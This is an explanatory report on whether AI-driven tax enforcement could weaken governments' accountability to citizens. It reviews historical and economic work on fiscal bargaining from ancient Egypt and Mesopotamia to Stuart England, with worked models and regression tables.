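# Could AI tax enforcement make governments less accountable to their citizens?

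## The claim and the terms it uses

To collect a tax, a government has to work out what each person owes and then get the money. Governments have differed a great deal in how much help they needed from taxpayers to do this. A collector who comes to a farming village after the harvest, with no record of who farms which field, has to rely on the people who will pay, or on a headman who is their neighbour, to say what the village grew. If a tax office already has records of every resident's wages and bank interest, and employers deduct the tax before paying their workers, nobody has to ask the workers anything.

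Many historians and political scientists think that rulers' difficulty in collecting taxes helped to make governments answerable to their people. Rulers who could not collect taxes without help had to offer something in return, and some offered a say in how they governed. If that is right, a state that can use artificial intelligence (AI) to tax people without their help may have less reason to answer to them. Tax offices use AI to match records, trace links between companies and choose whom to audit. The law professor William Byrnes describes it as "a mechanism for converting data into enforcement capacity". The International Growth Centre reports that 80 per cent of the tax authorities in a survey had AI-based processes in use, or nearly so, by the end of 2025.

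### Four links

The claim is a chain, and each link has a name here because the evidence for them comes from different centuries.

1. *Dependence*: states needed taxpayers' cooperation in order to collect.
2. *Leverage*: that need made governments more accountable.
3. *Replacement*: AI removes the need.
4. *Decline*: once the need has gone, accountability falls.

In this report, *taxpayer cooperation* means the honest reporting, payment without force, and help from local people and officials that a state needs to collect taxes. *Accountability* is the ability of citizens to make those who govern explain their actions, and to sanction or remove them. *Representation* is narrower and means having a standing body of people who speak for others and whose consent the government needs. A council of landowners can have that power in a country where almost nobody votes, so evidence that taxes produced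 representation does not by itself show that they produced democracy, or that most people could hold anyone to account.

*Assessment* means working out what each person owes, and *enforcement* means making them pay it. Assessment depends on *legibility*, which is how well the state can see what people earn, own and produce. Two modern arrangements make wages highly legible. Under *third-party reporting*, employers, banks or buyers tell the tax office what a taxpayer received. Under *withholding*, the employer or other payer deducts the tax before the taxpayer gets the money.

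Any of the four links can break. Dependence fails if rulers could measure harvests or seize goods without anyone's help. Leverage fails if rulers won cooperation by offering something other than accountability, such as protection or tax exemptions for the powerful, or if accountability grew from other causes. It also fails where taxpayers had nothing to bargain with, so a king could depend entirely on his peasants' grain without being accountable to them. *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States* sets out a theory in which rulers who rely heavily on taxpayers' money or labour should become more accountable, while rulers whose subjects have few resources for bargaining should stay coercive.

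AI may do little to reduce governments' need for people's cooperation in collecting taxes. It may depend on the same employers, honest records and willing officials as before, or withholding may have removed most of that need decades ago. Elections, courts and newspapers may also keep governments accountable long after the fiscal need that helped to create them has gone.

Since the claim needs all four links, modest doubts about each add up quickly. If each link has a 70 per cent chance of holding when the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 24 per cent chance. This calculation is crude because it treats each link as either true or false, whereas AI might remove part of the need, for some taxpayers, and accountability might fall somewhat.

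Some writers treat the link between a government's need for taxpayers and its accountability almost as a law. Independent Media Institute's *Democracy Depends on Broad-Based Taxation* (2026) calls representation, voice and accountability "structural consequences" of taxation. A few well-chosen counterexamples would refute this strong version. A weaker version, in which the need for taxpayers was one cause of accountability among several, is much harder to refute, but it gives less reason for alarm about AI because the other causes might remain even if that one disappeared.

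### Why force alone is costly

The dependence link rests on an idea from the American political scientist Margaret Levi. Levi's *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) follows the politics of revenue from republican Rome through medieval and Renaissance France and England to the income taxes of Britain and Australia. Levi assumes that rulers are "predatory", meaning that they try to raise as much revenue as they can, whatever they want it for. *Hükmetmek ve Gelir Üzerine* (Yücedoğru and Akçaoğlu, 2022), a review of the book, describes three constraints on them. The first is their bargaining power against the people they tax. The second is transaction costs, the costs of negotiating a tax policy and carrying it out. The third is the ruler's discount rate, or how much less the ruler values revenue next year than revenue today. For example, a king who expects to lose the throne by spring has little reason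 to leave farmers enough seed for the next crop.

Relying on force raises a ruler's transaction costs, because the ruler has to find out what every household has, watch for concealment and send someone to punish each refusal. According to the page on Levi's work from the Skytte Prize, a political science award she won in 2019, rulers without consent may also have to wall people in, spy on them and buy them off, and still face the danger of revolt.

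Most rulers therefore want people to pay without direct force. Levi calls this *quasi-voluntary compliance*, in which people choose to pay but know that the state punishes those who refuse. According to Yücedoğru and Akçaoğlu's account of the 1988 book, taxpayers keep paying as long as they think that they get value for their money and that others pay their share. When they stop believing this, compliance falls, and restoring it often takes something on the scale of a war or a revolution. Levi (1996), in *A State of Trust*, adds that officials who can trust citizens carry out policy more easily and at lower cost.

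American tax officials use a similar phrase, "voluntary compliance", in a narrower sense. According to *What Does Voluntary Tax Compliance Mean?*, the US government means that people do what the law requires without direct compulsion from the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency. The phrase describes only conduct, so it covers people who pay out of fear as well as those who pay out of public spirit.

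Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, sorts the motives behind what looks like the same behaviour into three cases. A person who thinks the government neither trustworthy nor legitimate complies only under coercion. A person who thinks it trustworthy complies if the government also makes free-riders (people who take the benefits without paying) comply. A person who thinks it both trustworthy and legitimate complies without coercion, whatever others do.

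The middle case, quasi-voluntary compliance, complicates the idea that AI enforcement would replace willing payment, because these taxpayers want the state to catch cheats. Levi (2022), in *Trustworthy Government*, counts the ability to identify and punish free-riders among the things that make a government worthy of trust. Better detection could therefore raise quasi-voluntary compliance and leave the government as dependent on its citizens' good opinion as before. It could also make that good opinion unnecessary. Which happens probably depends less on the software than on whether the government still has to persuade people that the tax is fair.

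An older disagreement about where effective states come from underlies the claim. *State Capacity, Reciprocity, and the Social Contract* (Besley, 2019) distinguishes two views. One, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes, puts coercive power first and holds that a state works when it can make people obey. The other, which Besley associates with John Locke, Jean-Jacques Rousseau and Levi, treats the state as an exchange in which citizens accept obligations and may withdraw their cooperation if the government does not keep its side. AI adds to the state's coercive power, and the collection worry is that a government with enough of that power can stop keeping its side of the exchange.

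### How taxpayers put pressure on a state

Refusing to report income honestly is only one way people can make a tax harder for a government to levy.

- *Hiding income.* People leave earnings off the return, deal in cash or invent expenses.
- *Moving away.* They take themselves, their money or their business to a place that taxes less. Herzberg (2026), in *Taxation Without Consent*, raises this about the proposed one-time tax on billionaires in California, whose residents are free to leave for another state.
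- *Working less.* They turn down overtime, retire early or plant a smaller field, and the state collects a share of a smaller total.
- *Refusing together.* A village, a trade or a whole region declines to pay, sometimes with violence.
- *Voting.* They remove the people who set the tax.
- *Protesting.* They march, strike or petition, about the tax or about anything else the government does.

People can hide income or property, move away, or work less without organising. Together, these responses determine the *elasticity of the tax base*, which is how much the taxable amount shrinks when the tax rate rises. A very elastic base limits even a ruler who doesn't care about public opinion, because past some point a higher rate brings in less money. Refusal, votes and protest work only when many people take part, which depends on people noticing the tax and resenting it. How much people notice a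 tax is called *tax salience*.

Enforcement technology directly affects only the hiding of income. The standard economic model of evasion, which Besley traces to Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo in 1972, explains how. In its simplest form, the tax rate is *t*, the tax office detects hidden income with probability *p*, and a person it catches must pay a charge *f* on each hidden dollar, covering both tax and fine. Hiding a dollar pays off on average only if *t* is greater than *p* × *f*. With a tax of 30 cents and a charge of 60 cents, hiding income no longer pays off once *p* reaches one half. Record-matching and AI raise *p*. Besley adds that economists now widely regard this model as incomplete because it omits other reasons people pay taxes, such as fairness.

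Under the formula, taxpayers can still emigrate, work less or vote for the opposition. Even if a tax office knows exactly what a surgeon earns, it collects nothing from operations the surgeon decides not to perform.

The boundary is less clear for collective refusal. When an employer withholds the tax, the worker never holds the money and so cannot refuse to hand it over. A tax strike then needs employers to join, or it has to become a strike from work. The government's information may also affect what a revolt can achieve. *No Taxation without Administration*, by Branislav Slantchev and Troy Kravitz, models a Crown that no institution restrains but that knows little about its subjects' wealth. Revolts are useful to this Crown because people who resist even when resistance looks futile give credible evidence that the burden is too heavy. A government with everyone's income on file has less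 to learn from a revolt, and perhaps less reason to heed one. These effects are indirect, though, and their size is an empirical question. Police use of AI to watch or break up protests could have a much more direct effect, but that is a different technology used by a different part of the state.

Hiding income is also an ambiguous form of pressure. Levi lists tax evasion alongside avoidance of military service as a possible form of protest, but adds that it sometimes reflects only greed, laziness or ignorance. If most evasion is motivated by greed, stopping it takes away little of citizens' political voice.

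### Collection and revenue source

Two arguments link AI and tax to accountability, and writers often treat them as one. In the *collection argument*, people still pay taxes, but the state no longer needs their cooperation to collect them. In the *revenue-source argument*, AI profits replace people's work as the source of tax revenue. The collection argument is the main subject here.

The revenue-source argument uses the idea of *rent*, income from owning a scarce asset such as an oil field, which a government can collect with little work by its citizens. A *rentier state* gets most of its revenue from rents rather than from taxes on its population. Brookings' *Future Tax Policy* describes the argument's economic premise, a future in which AI gradually displaces workers and the owners of capital take a growing share of income. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025)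 concludes that a state funded by AI profits would have little reason to secure its citizens' representation.

The two arguments differ in how much the government depends on its citizens' earnings. Under the collection argument, it loses money if they emigrate, fall ill or stop working, so it has a selfish reason to keep them productive. Under the revenue-source argument, even that reason weakens. The revenue-source argument is more frightening in this respect, but it requires a much larger change in the economy, while the collection argument requires only a better tax office. The remedies also differ. Legal limits on what a tax office may do would address the collection worry but would do little to restrain a state that had no use for its citizens' taxes.

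### Which period bears on which link

Ancient and medieval harvest taxes bear on dependence, since some rulers could measure a crop themselves and others had to ask. The classic cases for studying leverage are the parliaments and assemblies of Europe and America between 1200 and 1800. The *bargaining account* holds that rulers gave up power in exchange for taxes they could not otherwise collect. The rival *compulsion account* holds that representation arose where rulers were already strong enough to tax and to summon the powerful. If the compulsion account is right, a more capable tax office would not necessarily make a government less accountable.

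The closest precedent for AI tax enforcement is the spread of withholding and third-party reporting in the twentieth century. These methods let governments tax wages with far less reliance on workers' honesty, so the record of those decades bears on replacement and decline. Oil states since 1970 also provide evidence on decline, but it concerns the source of revenue, and an oil state that taxes nobody is an imperfect guide to a state that taxes everybody efficiently. Local studies since 2010 examine leverage on a smaller scale by comparing people who face a new tax with similar people who do not. Evidence on replacement has to come from what tax offices now do with data and AI. The most direct evidence on decline has to come from places where governments have already automated enforcement, and that record covers only a few years.

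## Ancient and medieval rulers: measure the harvest or ask a council

Most early states taxed farmers, and their rulers rarely saw the crop grow. When a harvest looked poor, the farmers knew whether the cause was bad weather or hidden grain, but the ruler had to guess. Stasavage (2020) points out in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* that guessing too low gives up revenue, while guessing too high may drive people to revolt or leave. A ruler could ask the people who knew and give them some say in government in return, or find a way to measure the crop without them. The oldest form of the claim is that rulers consulted their people only when they could not see what those people produced.

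### What a ruler gains from seeing the harvest

The economists Mayshar, Moav and Neeman (2017) worked out the logic in a small mathematical model in *Geography, Transparency, and Institutions*. They call legibility "transparency" and ask how much of it it takes to change how a ruler treats a farmer.

Each plot of land has one tenant, and each year its crop is either high (*H*) or low (*L*). The crop is high only if the tenant works hard and the year is good. A year is good with probability *p*, and the tenant decides how hard to work before knowing whether it will be. The ruler sees the crop but not the tenant's effort or the year's luck, so a low crop could mean a lazy tenant or a bad year.

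After the tenant has chosen, both see a signal about the year, such as the height of a river's flood. The signal is right with probability *q*. At *q* = 0.5 it is no better than a coin toss, and at *q* = 1 it is always right.

The ruler always pays a basic wage that covers the tenant's subsistence (*m*) and the cost of working hard (γ). This wage alone gives the tenant no reason to work hard, so the ruler adds one of two incentives. With rewards only, the tenant gets a bonus after a high crop and never loses the land. With rewards plus eviction, the tenant gets a smaller bonus, and the ruler evicts the tenant if the crop is low when the signal indicates a good year. Eviction costs the ruler *x*, which covers lost output and finding and training a replacement.

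When the signal is unreliable, the ruler sometimes evicts farmers who worked hard. This happens when the year was bad but the signal wrongly marked it as good, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The benefit of eviction is that fear of losing the farm also motivates farmers, so the ruler can pay a smaller bonus. As *q* rises, mistaken evictions become rarer and the threat becomes more effective.

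The paper's example sets *H* = 1.1, *L* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.8, so the average crop is 1, or about 1.5 tons of grain. Subsistence costs 0.5 and effort costs 0.1. The discount factor δ is 0.75, so tenants value next year's income at three quarters of this year's. Evicting and replacing a tenant costs two average crops.

With rewards only, the basic wage is 0.6. The bonus must average 0.1 to make up for the tenant's effort, and the tenant collects it in four years out of five, so it is 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125. The tenant expects 0.70 and the ruler keeps 0.30. The accuracy of the signal makes no difference, because the ruler does not use it.

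With eviction and a perfect signal, the bonus drops to about 0.037. The tenant expects about 0.63 and the ruler about 0.37. Between these extremes, the ruler switches to eviction when the saving on bonuses equals the cost of mistaken evictions:

*pq*δγ ÷ [1 − δ(*p* + *q* − 2*pq*)] = (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*x*

With the example's numbers this reduces to 9*q*² + 2*q* − 8 = 0, which gives *q* ≈ 0.84.

| Signal accuracy | Ruler's method | Tenant's expected income | Ruler's expected income | Lost to mistaken evictions |
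|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.84 | Rewards only | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Just above 0.84 | Rewards plus eviction | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Rewards plus eviction | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0 |

Improving the signal from useless to fairly good changes nothing for anyone. At the switch, the tenant loses almost everything there is to lose, while the ruler is no better off. Beyond that point, the ruler gains mostly by evicting fewer innocent people. The switch also depends on how easily the ruler can replace a tenant. If an eviction lost the ruler one average crop instead of two, the switch would come at about 0.71 by the same equation.

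The tenant's income falls by only a tenth, but what is left after subtracting bare subsistence and effort falls from 0.10 to 0.03. The tenant also loses security. Mayshar and colleagues treat a farmer whom the ruler never evicts as the owner of the land in practice, so in their theory farmers had property rights where rulers could not observe farming well enough to do without such rights. They report similar results for a version in which farmers hide grain instead of shirking, which is closer to tax evasion.

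The model concerns land tenure and includes no parliaments, councils, voting or bargaining. In it, the ruler already has a monopoly on force and tenants cannot revolt. A farmer on illegible land keeps the farm because eviction would be unprofitable for the ruler, but still cannot make the ruler explain anything. So the model supports only the narrower claim that ignorance makes a ruler give something up, which the ruler can take back once the information is good enough.

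### Egypt and the two Mesopotamias

Mayshar and colleagues extend the model to a king who collects through district governors. A governor can report a bad harvest and keep part of a good one, and he stays in his job if the king cannot tell. If the king has good information about the district, the governor becomes a replaceable employee. Mayshar and colleagues then compare three ancient societies, from roughly 3000 to 1000 BCE, that differed in how much kings and local lords could observe.

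In Egypt, the Nile flooded the valley each summer. Farmers trapped the water behind dikes for about two months, and the crop then grew entirely on the moisture left in the soil. Fields were much alike within and across basins, so the height of the flood indicated how large everyone's harvest would be. Egyptians recorded the yearly peak as early as the third millennium BCE. In the Middle Ages, officials used gauges called Nilometers to predict revenue and set each district's taxes, and some scholars conjecture that the pharaohs did the same. In principle, all the land belonged to the pharaoh. The few private leases that survive from antiquity ran for a single year. In the early Old Kingdom, provincial governors did not inherit their posts, and the king could dismiss them.

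Southern Mesopotamia, now southern Iraq, also depended on rivers, but the Tigris and Euphrates ran low when the fields needed water and high at harvest time, so farmers needed canals. The families who controlled the canal junctions knew the state of the fields below them and kept their farmers as sharecroppers. A distant king, however, could not manage the canals without these families. Sargon of Akkad united the region in about 2350 BCE, and his state lasted less than two centuries. The kings of Ur later built a state that lasted about a century.

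Kings of the southern cities governed alongside councils of elders and assemblies of landowners, merchants and artisans. Mayshar and colleagues suggest that a would-be despot could not raise enough revenue without the local elite, who understood the countryside. This is the earliest setting for the bargaining account. The canal-owning families had leverage, but their sharecroppers, whose work they could observe perfectly, did not.

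Farmers in northern Mesopotamia relied on patchy rain over uneven ground, so even a nearby lord could not easily tell a lazy farmer from an unlucky one. Many families there owned the land they worked, as clay tablets from the town of Nuzi show for the mid-second millennium BCE. City-states stayed small, typically controlling land within about five kilometres of the city.

The pattern fits the theory well, but with only three cases, several theories can fit. Evidence about Egyptian tenancy is so thin that historians fill the gaps with evidence from the medieval period and the nineteenth century. Mayshar and colleagues also count the southern families' control of water as a kind of transparency, although a lord who can shut off a farmer's canal has power over him as well as information. Other scholars explain Egypt by its deserts, which made it hard for peasants to flee. Mayshar and colleagues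 rightly reply that the deserts do not explain why north and south Mesopotamia differed, but the deserts could still explain much of what happened in Egypt.

The choice of which early states to study also creates a selection problem. *Historical Government* (Heldring 2025) compares the societies that scholars usually list as the first states with others they leave out, and finds that some of the excluded ones looked very similar. Heldring concludes that the field needs more tests of how states formed. A larger sample helps with this, and Mayshar and colleagues cite a study that uses one. In that study, Thilo Huning and Fabian Wahl found that medieval German territories were larger where soil quality was easier to observe.

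### Councils in 158 societies

Ahmed and Stasavage (2020) argue in *Origins of Early Democracy* that rulers were more likely to share power with a council when they lacked the information to tax well, because giving people a role in governing was a way to get that information. They test this on the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a set of 186 societies that anthropologists have coded for comparison. About 60 per cent of the societies in the main test had a local or central council.

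Nobody can directly measure what early rulers did not know about harvests, so Ahmed and Stasavage use variation in the land as a substitute. For each society they take nine squares of a map grid, each about nine kilometres across at the equator, and calculate how much the potential crop, in calories per hectare, varies between them. If every square could yield the same, as in a Nile basin, a ruler who knows the yield of one field knows the yield of the others, but if yields differ from one valley to the next, the ruler has more to ask about.

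Ahmed and Stasavage report in *Origins of Early Democracy Appendix* how strongly this unevenness is associated with having a council. The table below gives each estimate's standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, in brackets. If an estimate is smaller than about twice its standard error, the true value could easily be zero.

| Test | Coefficient | Societies |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, comparing societies within the same world region and with similar geography | 0.064 (0.022) | 158 |
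| The same, also holding constant the principal crop | 0.052 (0.032) | 128 |
| The same, also holding constant the staple type | 0.052 (0.025) | 156 |
| Only the change in unevenness from crops that spread between continents after 1500 | 0.029 (0.015) | 158 |

The measure of unevenness behaves roughly like a logarithm, so a coefficient of 0.064 means that societies on land twice as uneven were about four percentage points more likely to have a council, and those on land ten times as uneven about 15 points more likely. The difference is real but modest, and even with region and geography included, the model accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between societies. Holding the crop constant barely changes the estimate but makes it less certain, partly because fewer societies remain in the sample.

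The test using crops that arrived after 1500 is useful because ancient rulers did not choose when maize or potatoes would cross the Atlantic. Ahmed and Stasavage also check whether uneven land might produce councils in another way, such as by making neighbours trade or share food. Uneven land did not predict more trade. In the smaller group of about 75 societies with records of food scarcity or food sharing, the link between uneven land and councils stayed about the same size.

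Other results are less clear-cut. The link is strong in the eastern Americas (0.255) and absent in Africa (−0.029). Ahmed and Stasavage expected regional differences, because in their theory a ruler's ignorance matters only where people can plausibly revolt or leave. But without a measure of how easily people could do so in each region, that explanation would fit almost any pattern. After controlling for unevenness, societies near a major river were also about 18 percentage points more likely to have a council, the opposite of what generalising from the Nile would suggest.

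All of these figures are correlations across societies that anthropologists observed once, so they do not show whether rulers who learned to measure the harvest then dismissed their councils. Unevenness may also be correlated with features of a place that the controls miss.

The outcome measure is also crude. In *Origins of early democracy*, a reappraisal of this work, the political scientist Carugati objects that "democracy" in these studies means only that a council was present, so a dozen hereditary clan heads count the same as an open village meeting. Stasavage estimates that two thirds of councils involved broad participation by the community, which leaves a third that involved mostly elites. As this report defines the terms, the data bear on representation but very little on accountability, because they don't record whether a council could sanction or remove a ruler. Carugati is retesting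 the account with new data that distinguish kinds of collective government in communities from the fourth millennium BCE to the twentieth century.

### Officials in place of councils

A ruler who lacked information could also hire people to collect it. Ahmed and Stasavage count a society as having a bureaucracy if it had at least one full-time official who was not related to the head of government, and their results suggest that such officials could replace a council. In the book, Stasavage explains that officials needed writing to report over long distances, geometry to survey fields and some knowledge of soils to set different rates for different land. Intensive farming helped them because it made fields more regular and easier to assess. Advances in learning could therefore strengthen autocrats, as AI could today.

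Early China is Stasavage's main example. The Shang dynasty (second millennium BCE) chose its kings by a strict rule of inheritance, with no sign of a council's involvement, and raised armies of tens of thousands. Its successors, the Western Zhou (1047 to 772 BCE), had a bureaucracy with separate administrations for the secretariat, the armies and the royal household. Many posts were hereditary at first, but appointment by merit gradually replaced inheritance. More than a thousand years later, under the Tang and Song dynasties, an examination system let emperors recruit officials without relying on powerful families, and anyone who wanted to belong to the elite had to join the state. A Chinese legend credits Yu the Great with surveying nine provinces and taxing each according to its soil. Stasavage does not believe the story, but he thinks early Chinese officials did have this kind of knowledge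 and that Europe had nothing like it.

By about the start of the first millennium CE, the Han empire had one official for every 440 subjects, a figure cited in the libertarian Cato Institute's 2020 review of Stasavage's book. This kind of administration raised a lot of revenue. Stasavage estimates that Song emperors in 1086 and the caliphs who ruled Iraq in 850 collected more than ten times the share of economic output that the kings of England and France did in about 1300.

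The caliphate is a good test of whether officials or culture determined how much rulers consulted their subjects. Rulers in Arabia before Islam governed through councils, and their nomadic subjects could move away if they disliked a decision. Then Arab armies conquered Iraq, where the Sasanian empire had recently built a bureaucracy to tax rich farmland. The conquerors took over its officials, and within decades the caliphate was hereditary and its rulers had little need to consult. Stasavage attributes this change to the inherited bureaucracy rather than to Islam, whose scripture recommends consultation. He adds that if the conquest had happened a century earlier, the Arabs would have had no such bureaucracy to inherit.

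Bureaucracy did not permanently solve the ruler's information problem, because officials also know things their ruler does not. Mayshar and colleagues cite research by Tuan-Hwee Sng and Chiaki Moriguchi on early modern China, where the territory was too large for emperors to supervise local officials. The officials extorted money, and the emperors kept official taxes low to avoid revolts. An AI system that replaced those officials would remove a limit on the ruler that the imperial examinations had left in place.

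A newer study complicates the idea that bureaucracy substitutes for shared power. In *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*, Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026) scored 31 past polities, some at more than one date, on how concentrated power was and how much ordinary people took part in governing. Among the 31 cases with enough evidence about officials, polities that appointed officials on merit and gave them defined duties tended to be less autocratic, and this accounted for about half of the variation. In autocracies, officials were more often the ruler's relatives and allies. Imperial China was an exception, an autocracy that chose its officials by examination, so who controls a capable tax bureaucracy probably matters more than whether one exists.

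Feinman and colleagues also found that rulers who got their revenue from mines, slave estates, trade routes or war booty were much more autocratic than others. This supports the argument about revenue sources more directly than the argument about collection. But the same experts scored each case on both its finances and its politics, which could make the link look stronger than it was.

### Whether the order of events matters

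If better information let ancient rulers do without councils, it could also weaken modern democracies, whose tax offices know far more than any pharaoh did. Stasavage argues that the effect depends on whether bureaucracy or government by consent came first. A ruler who already had a bureaucracy never needed consent, and people had little chance to demand it. Where consent was already established, rulers and people could build the bureaucracy together, and it then worked alongside the assembly. After the fall of Rome, Western Europe's kings were weak for so long that assemblies, most famously England's Parliament, became firmly established and learned to represent large territories before strong bureaucracies arrived. On this view, AI tax tools are much less dangerous where an elected parliament can control them than in a state that never had one.

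Ahmed and Stasavage's own model is less reassuring. They write that it does not imply any lasting effect of early councils, and that government by council should change as rulers find production easier to observe, possibly because of new technology. This is close to a direct statement of the collection argument. Yet some effect seems to have lasted, because modern countries whose past societies had councils score 1.14 points higher on a seven-point scale of limits on the executive (standard error 0.48, 73 countries). Old societies match modern borders poorly, though, and they remark that Canada does not owe its democracy to the Huron, who lived in the region and governed themselves through councils.

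*The Autocratic Legacy of Early Statehood* (Hariri 2012) offers another reason why places with early states became less democratic. Outside Europe, strong early states either fought off colonisation or gave colonisers a working administration to rule through. Weaker states received more settlers, who brought parliamentary ideas. That would produce much the same map of democracies and autocracies even if rulers had never sought consent because they didn't know how much they could tax.

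The Cato Institute's reviewer thinks the sequence argument encourages too much optimism, because a strong central state could be as dangerous late in a democracy's life as at its start. The reviewer notes that voters have backed dictators, including Napoleon III in France, Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and, in a sense, Hitler in Germany. Germany is a weak counterexample, since Prussia's rulers had an army that let them govern without assemblies long before Germany was a democracy. The general warning is harder to dismiss. When the United States adopted its constitution, opponents predicted that a federal power to tax would end in tyranny. Stasavage replies that it did not, and the reviewer answers that it still could. The United States now has about one public employee for every 15 residents, a far higher share than the Han empire had, even allowing for the teachers and firefighters in that count,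 and its voters still remove presidents. This is good evidence that consent can survive a large bureaucracy. But those employees are all people, and a government that wants to tax unlawfully still needs many of them to cooperate.

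## Europe and America, 1200 to 1800: did taxpayers buy representation?

Stasavage argues that Western Europe's assemblies took root while its kings were weak, but this leaves open what taxes had to do with it. Kings all over medieval Europe met assemblies of nobles, clergy and townsmen, and by 1700 many of those assemblies had lost their power or stopped meeting. England's Parliament survived and gained control of the king's money, so most theories about taxes and accountability begin with England. The bargaining account holds that English kings gave Parliament power because they could not get enough money any other way. The compulsion account holds that the kings were strong enough to make powerful people attend Parliament and to tax them.

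### The prince who ran out of money

*The Crisis of the Tax State*, a 1918 essay by the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, is the classic statement of the bargaining account. A medieval prince paid for his household and his wars out of his own lands and feudal dues, and had no general right to tax. When hired soldiers replaced knights who fought in return for land, war came to cost more than a prince's lands could yield. He had to admit to the estates, the assembled nobles, clergy and towns, that he could not pay, and argue that a war against the Turks, for instance, was their business as much as his. If they agreed, the war became a public matter, and in many places the estates went on to collect and manage the tax themselves. Schumpeter thought the modern state grew out of this exchange.

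The American sociologist Charles Tilly, in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), asked why the same pressure of war produced different governments. Merchants could hide coin or ship it abroad, so rulers who depended on them had to share power, as in the Italian city-states. Where wealth was mostly land worked by peasants, as in Russia, rulers did better by giving landlords power over the peasants in exchange for help extracting revenue from them. England fell in between, with a strong Crown and rich merchants. Its kings, Tilly wrote, "did not want a Parliament to form and assume ever-greater power", but conceded ground to one group after another to get money for war. In his account, a ruler's need for money gives people bargaining power only if they can withhold it.

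### Why a ruler gives way to people who can leave

Bates and Lien (1985) turned this idea into an economic model in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*. In the model, a ruler wants revenue, and taxpayers pay more willingly if he defers to their wishes about policy. Taxpayers get a better bargain when their assets are more mobile.

A stripped-down version with invented numbers gives the same result. Taxpayers own wealth worth 100, and the ruler taxes it at rate *t*. Some of the wealth moves out of his reach as the tax rises, and *e*, a simple measure of the elasticity of the tax base, is how fast it goes. If *e* is 1.5, each extra percentage point of tax drives away 1.5 of the 100. The ruler can also make a concession, *c*, such as dropping a war that the merchants hate. A concession of 0.05 keeps as much wealth within reach as a tax cut of five percentage points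 would. So:

revenue = 100 × *t* × [1 − *e* × (*t* − *c*)]

Multiplied out, this contains the term 100 × *e* × *t* × *c*, which is the extra revenue that the concession brings in. But the ruler wanted his war, so conceding costs him something. Suppose the cost is 100 × *k* × *c*² ÷ 2, where *k* is how much he minds. Small concessions are then cheap and large ones expensive, and his net gain is:

100 × (*e* × *t* × *c* − *k* × *c*² ÷ 2)

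The gain is zero when *c* = 0 and zero again when *c* = 2 × *e* × *t* ÷ *k*. In between it makes a symmetrical hump, so the best concession for the ruler is halfway:

*c* = *e* × *t* ÷ *k*

At a given tax rate, the concession is therefore proportional to *e*. With *k* = 2 and a tax of 20 per cent, merchants whose *e* is 1.5 get a concession worth 15 points of tax. It costs the ruler 2.25 and raises the merchants' taxes from 14 to 18.5. Farmers whose *e* is 0.3 get only 3 points, because pleasing them raises their taxes only from 18.8 to just under 19. The farmers do worse still if the ruler can also choose the tax rate, up to a ceiling of 60 per cent.

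| | Merchants (*e* = 1.5) | Farmers (*e* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Tax fixed at 20%: concession | 15 points | 3 points |
| Ruler sets the tax: rate | 53% | 60% |
| Ruler sets the tax: concession | 40 points | 9 points |
| Ruler sets the tax: rate minus concession | 13 points | 51 points |

In Bates and Lien's model, neither the number of farmers nor the justice of their complaints makes a difference. They present it as an account of the limits of democracy as well as its origins, because it gives control over policy to particular groups rather than to the whole population.

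The model also doesn't explain how taxpayers' bargaining power would produce a parliament. In 1568 the Ottoman sultan Selim II tried to dispossess the monks of Mount Athos, who threatened to sell their property and scatter around the world, depriving him of their taxes. Selim relented. The political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis, who rejects the bargaining account, tells the story in *Power over the most Powerful*, an essay published by the University of Oxford. The monks succeeded with the same threat that mobile taxpayers have in the model, but they won a change of policy that the sultan could have reversed, and the empire gained no representative assembly.

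### A promise the king could not take back

A ruler can go back on a concession once he has the money. This problem is central to the most influential version of the bargaining account, North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), which covers England under the Stuart kings and after.

An English king had to "live on his own", paying for ordinary government from Crown lands, customs duties and feudal rights. In 1617 these brought in £450,000, and James I spent £486,000. He and his son Charles I sold off Crown lands, which made later shortfalls worse. They also sold monopolies and titles, and forced people to lend. In 1617, for example, James borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year, and the lenders waited until 1628 to get it back. In 1640 Charles's government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safety.

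Parliament offered the king extra taxes on condition that he give up some of these practices, but he often sent it home instead. North and Weingast point out that refusing him money made things worse, because he then searched harder for revenue that needed nobody's consent. In the 1630s, higher customs duties almost made Charles solvent, and he ruled for eleven years without calling a Parliament. This is the closest English history comes to the collection argument, because the king found a tax that his officials could collect at the ports and stopped consulting the people who paid it. His rule without Parliament ended when he had to fight the Scots, a war that customs duties could not pay for.

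Civil war followed, then a republic, then the Stuarts again. In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament's leaders drove out James II and gave the throne to William and Mary on new terms. From then on only Parliament could authorise new taxes. It soon won the right to audit spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. In return, Parliament gave William enough money to fight France. North and Weingast think the arrangement lasted because both sides gained from it and because later kings knew Parliament had removed two of their predecessors.

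Their evidence is what lenders did next. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, yet the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent by 1731. James I had needed threats to raise a loan, but when the government sought a large one through the new Bank of England in 1694, investors put up a third of it on the first day.

Economic historians have questioned this for decades. The encyclopedia entry *The Glorious Revolution of 1688* accepts that the new balance of power made the government's promises more believable, but says the claim that it also made private property safer is more contentious. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, surveys the objections. Gregory Clark found that returns on English farmland barely moved through the Civil War and the Revolution, which would be surprising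 if property had been so insecure before. Other scholars found that credit had begun to improve before 1688, or took decades to improve afterwards.

Koyama's own explanation gives taxes a smaller role. In this account, English elites quarrelled over the king's powers, foreign policy and religion, and James II fell because his pro-Catholic policies drove away the Tories who had supported him. That seems right about why James lost his throne, but it doesn't address the terms on which William got his money, which are the part of the story that bears on tax and accountability.

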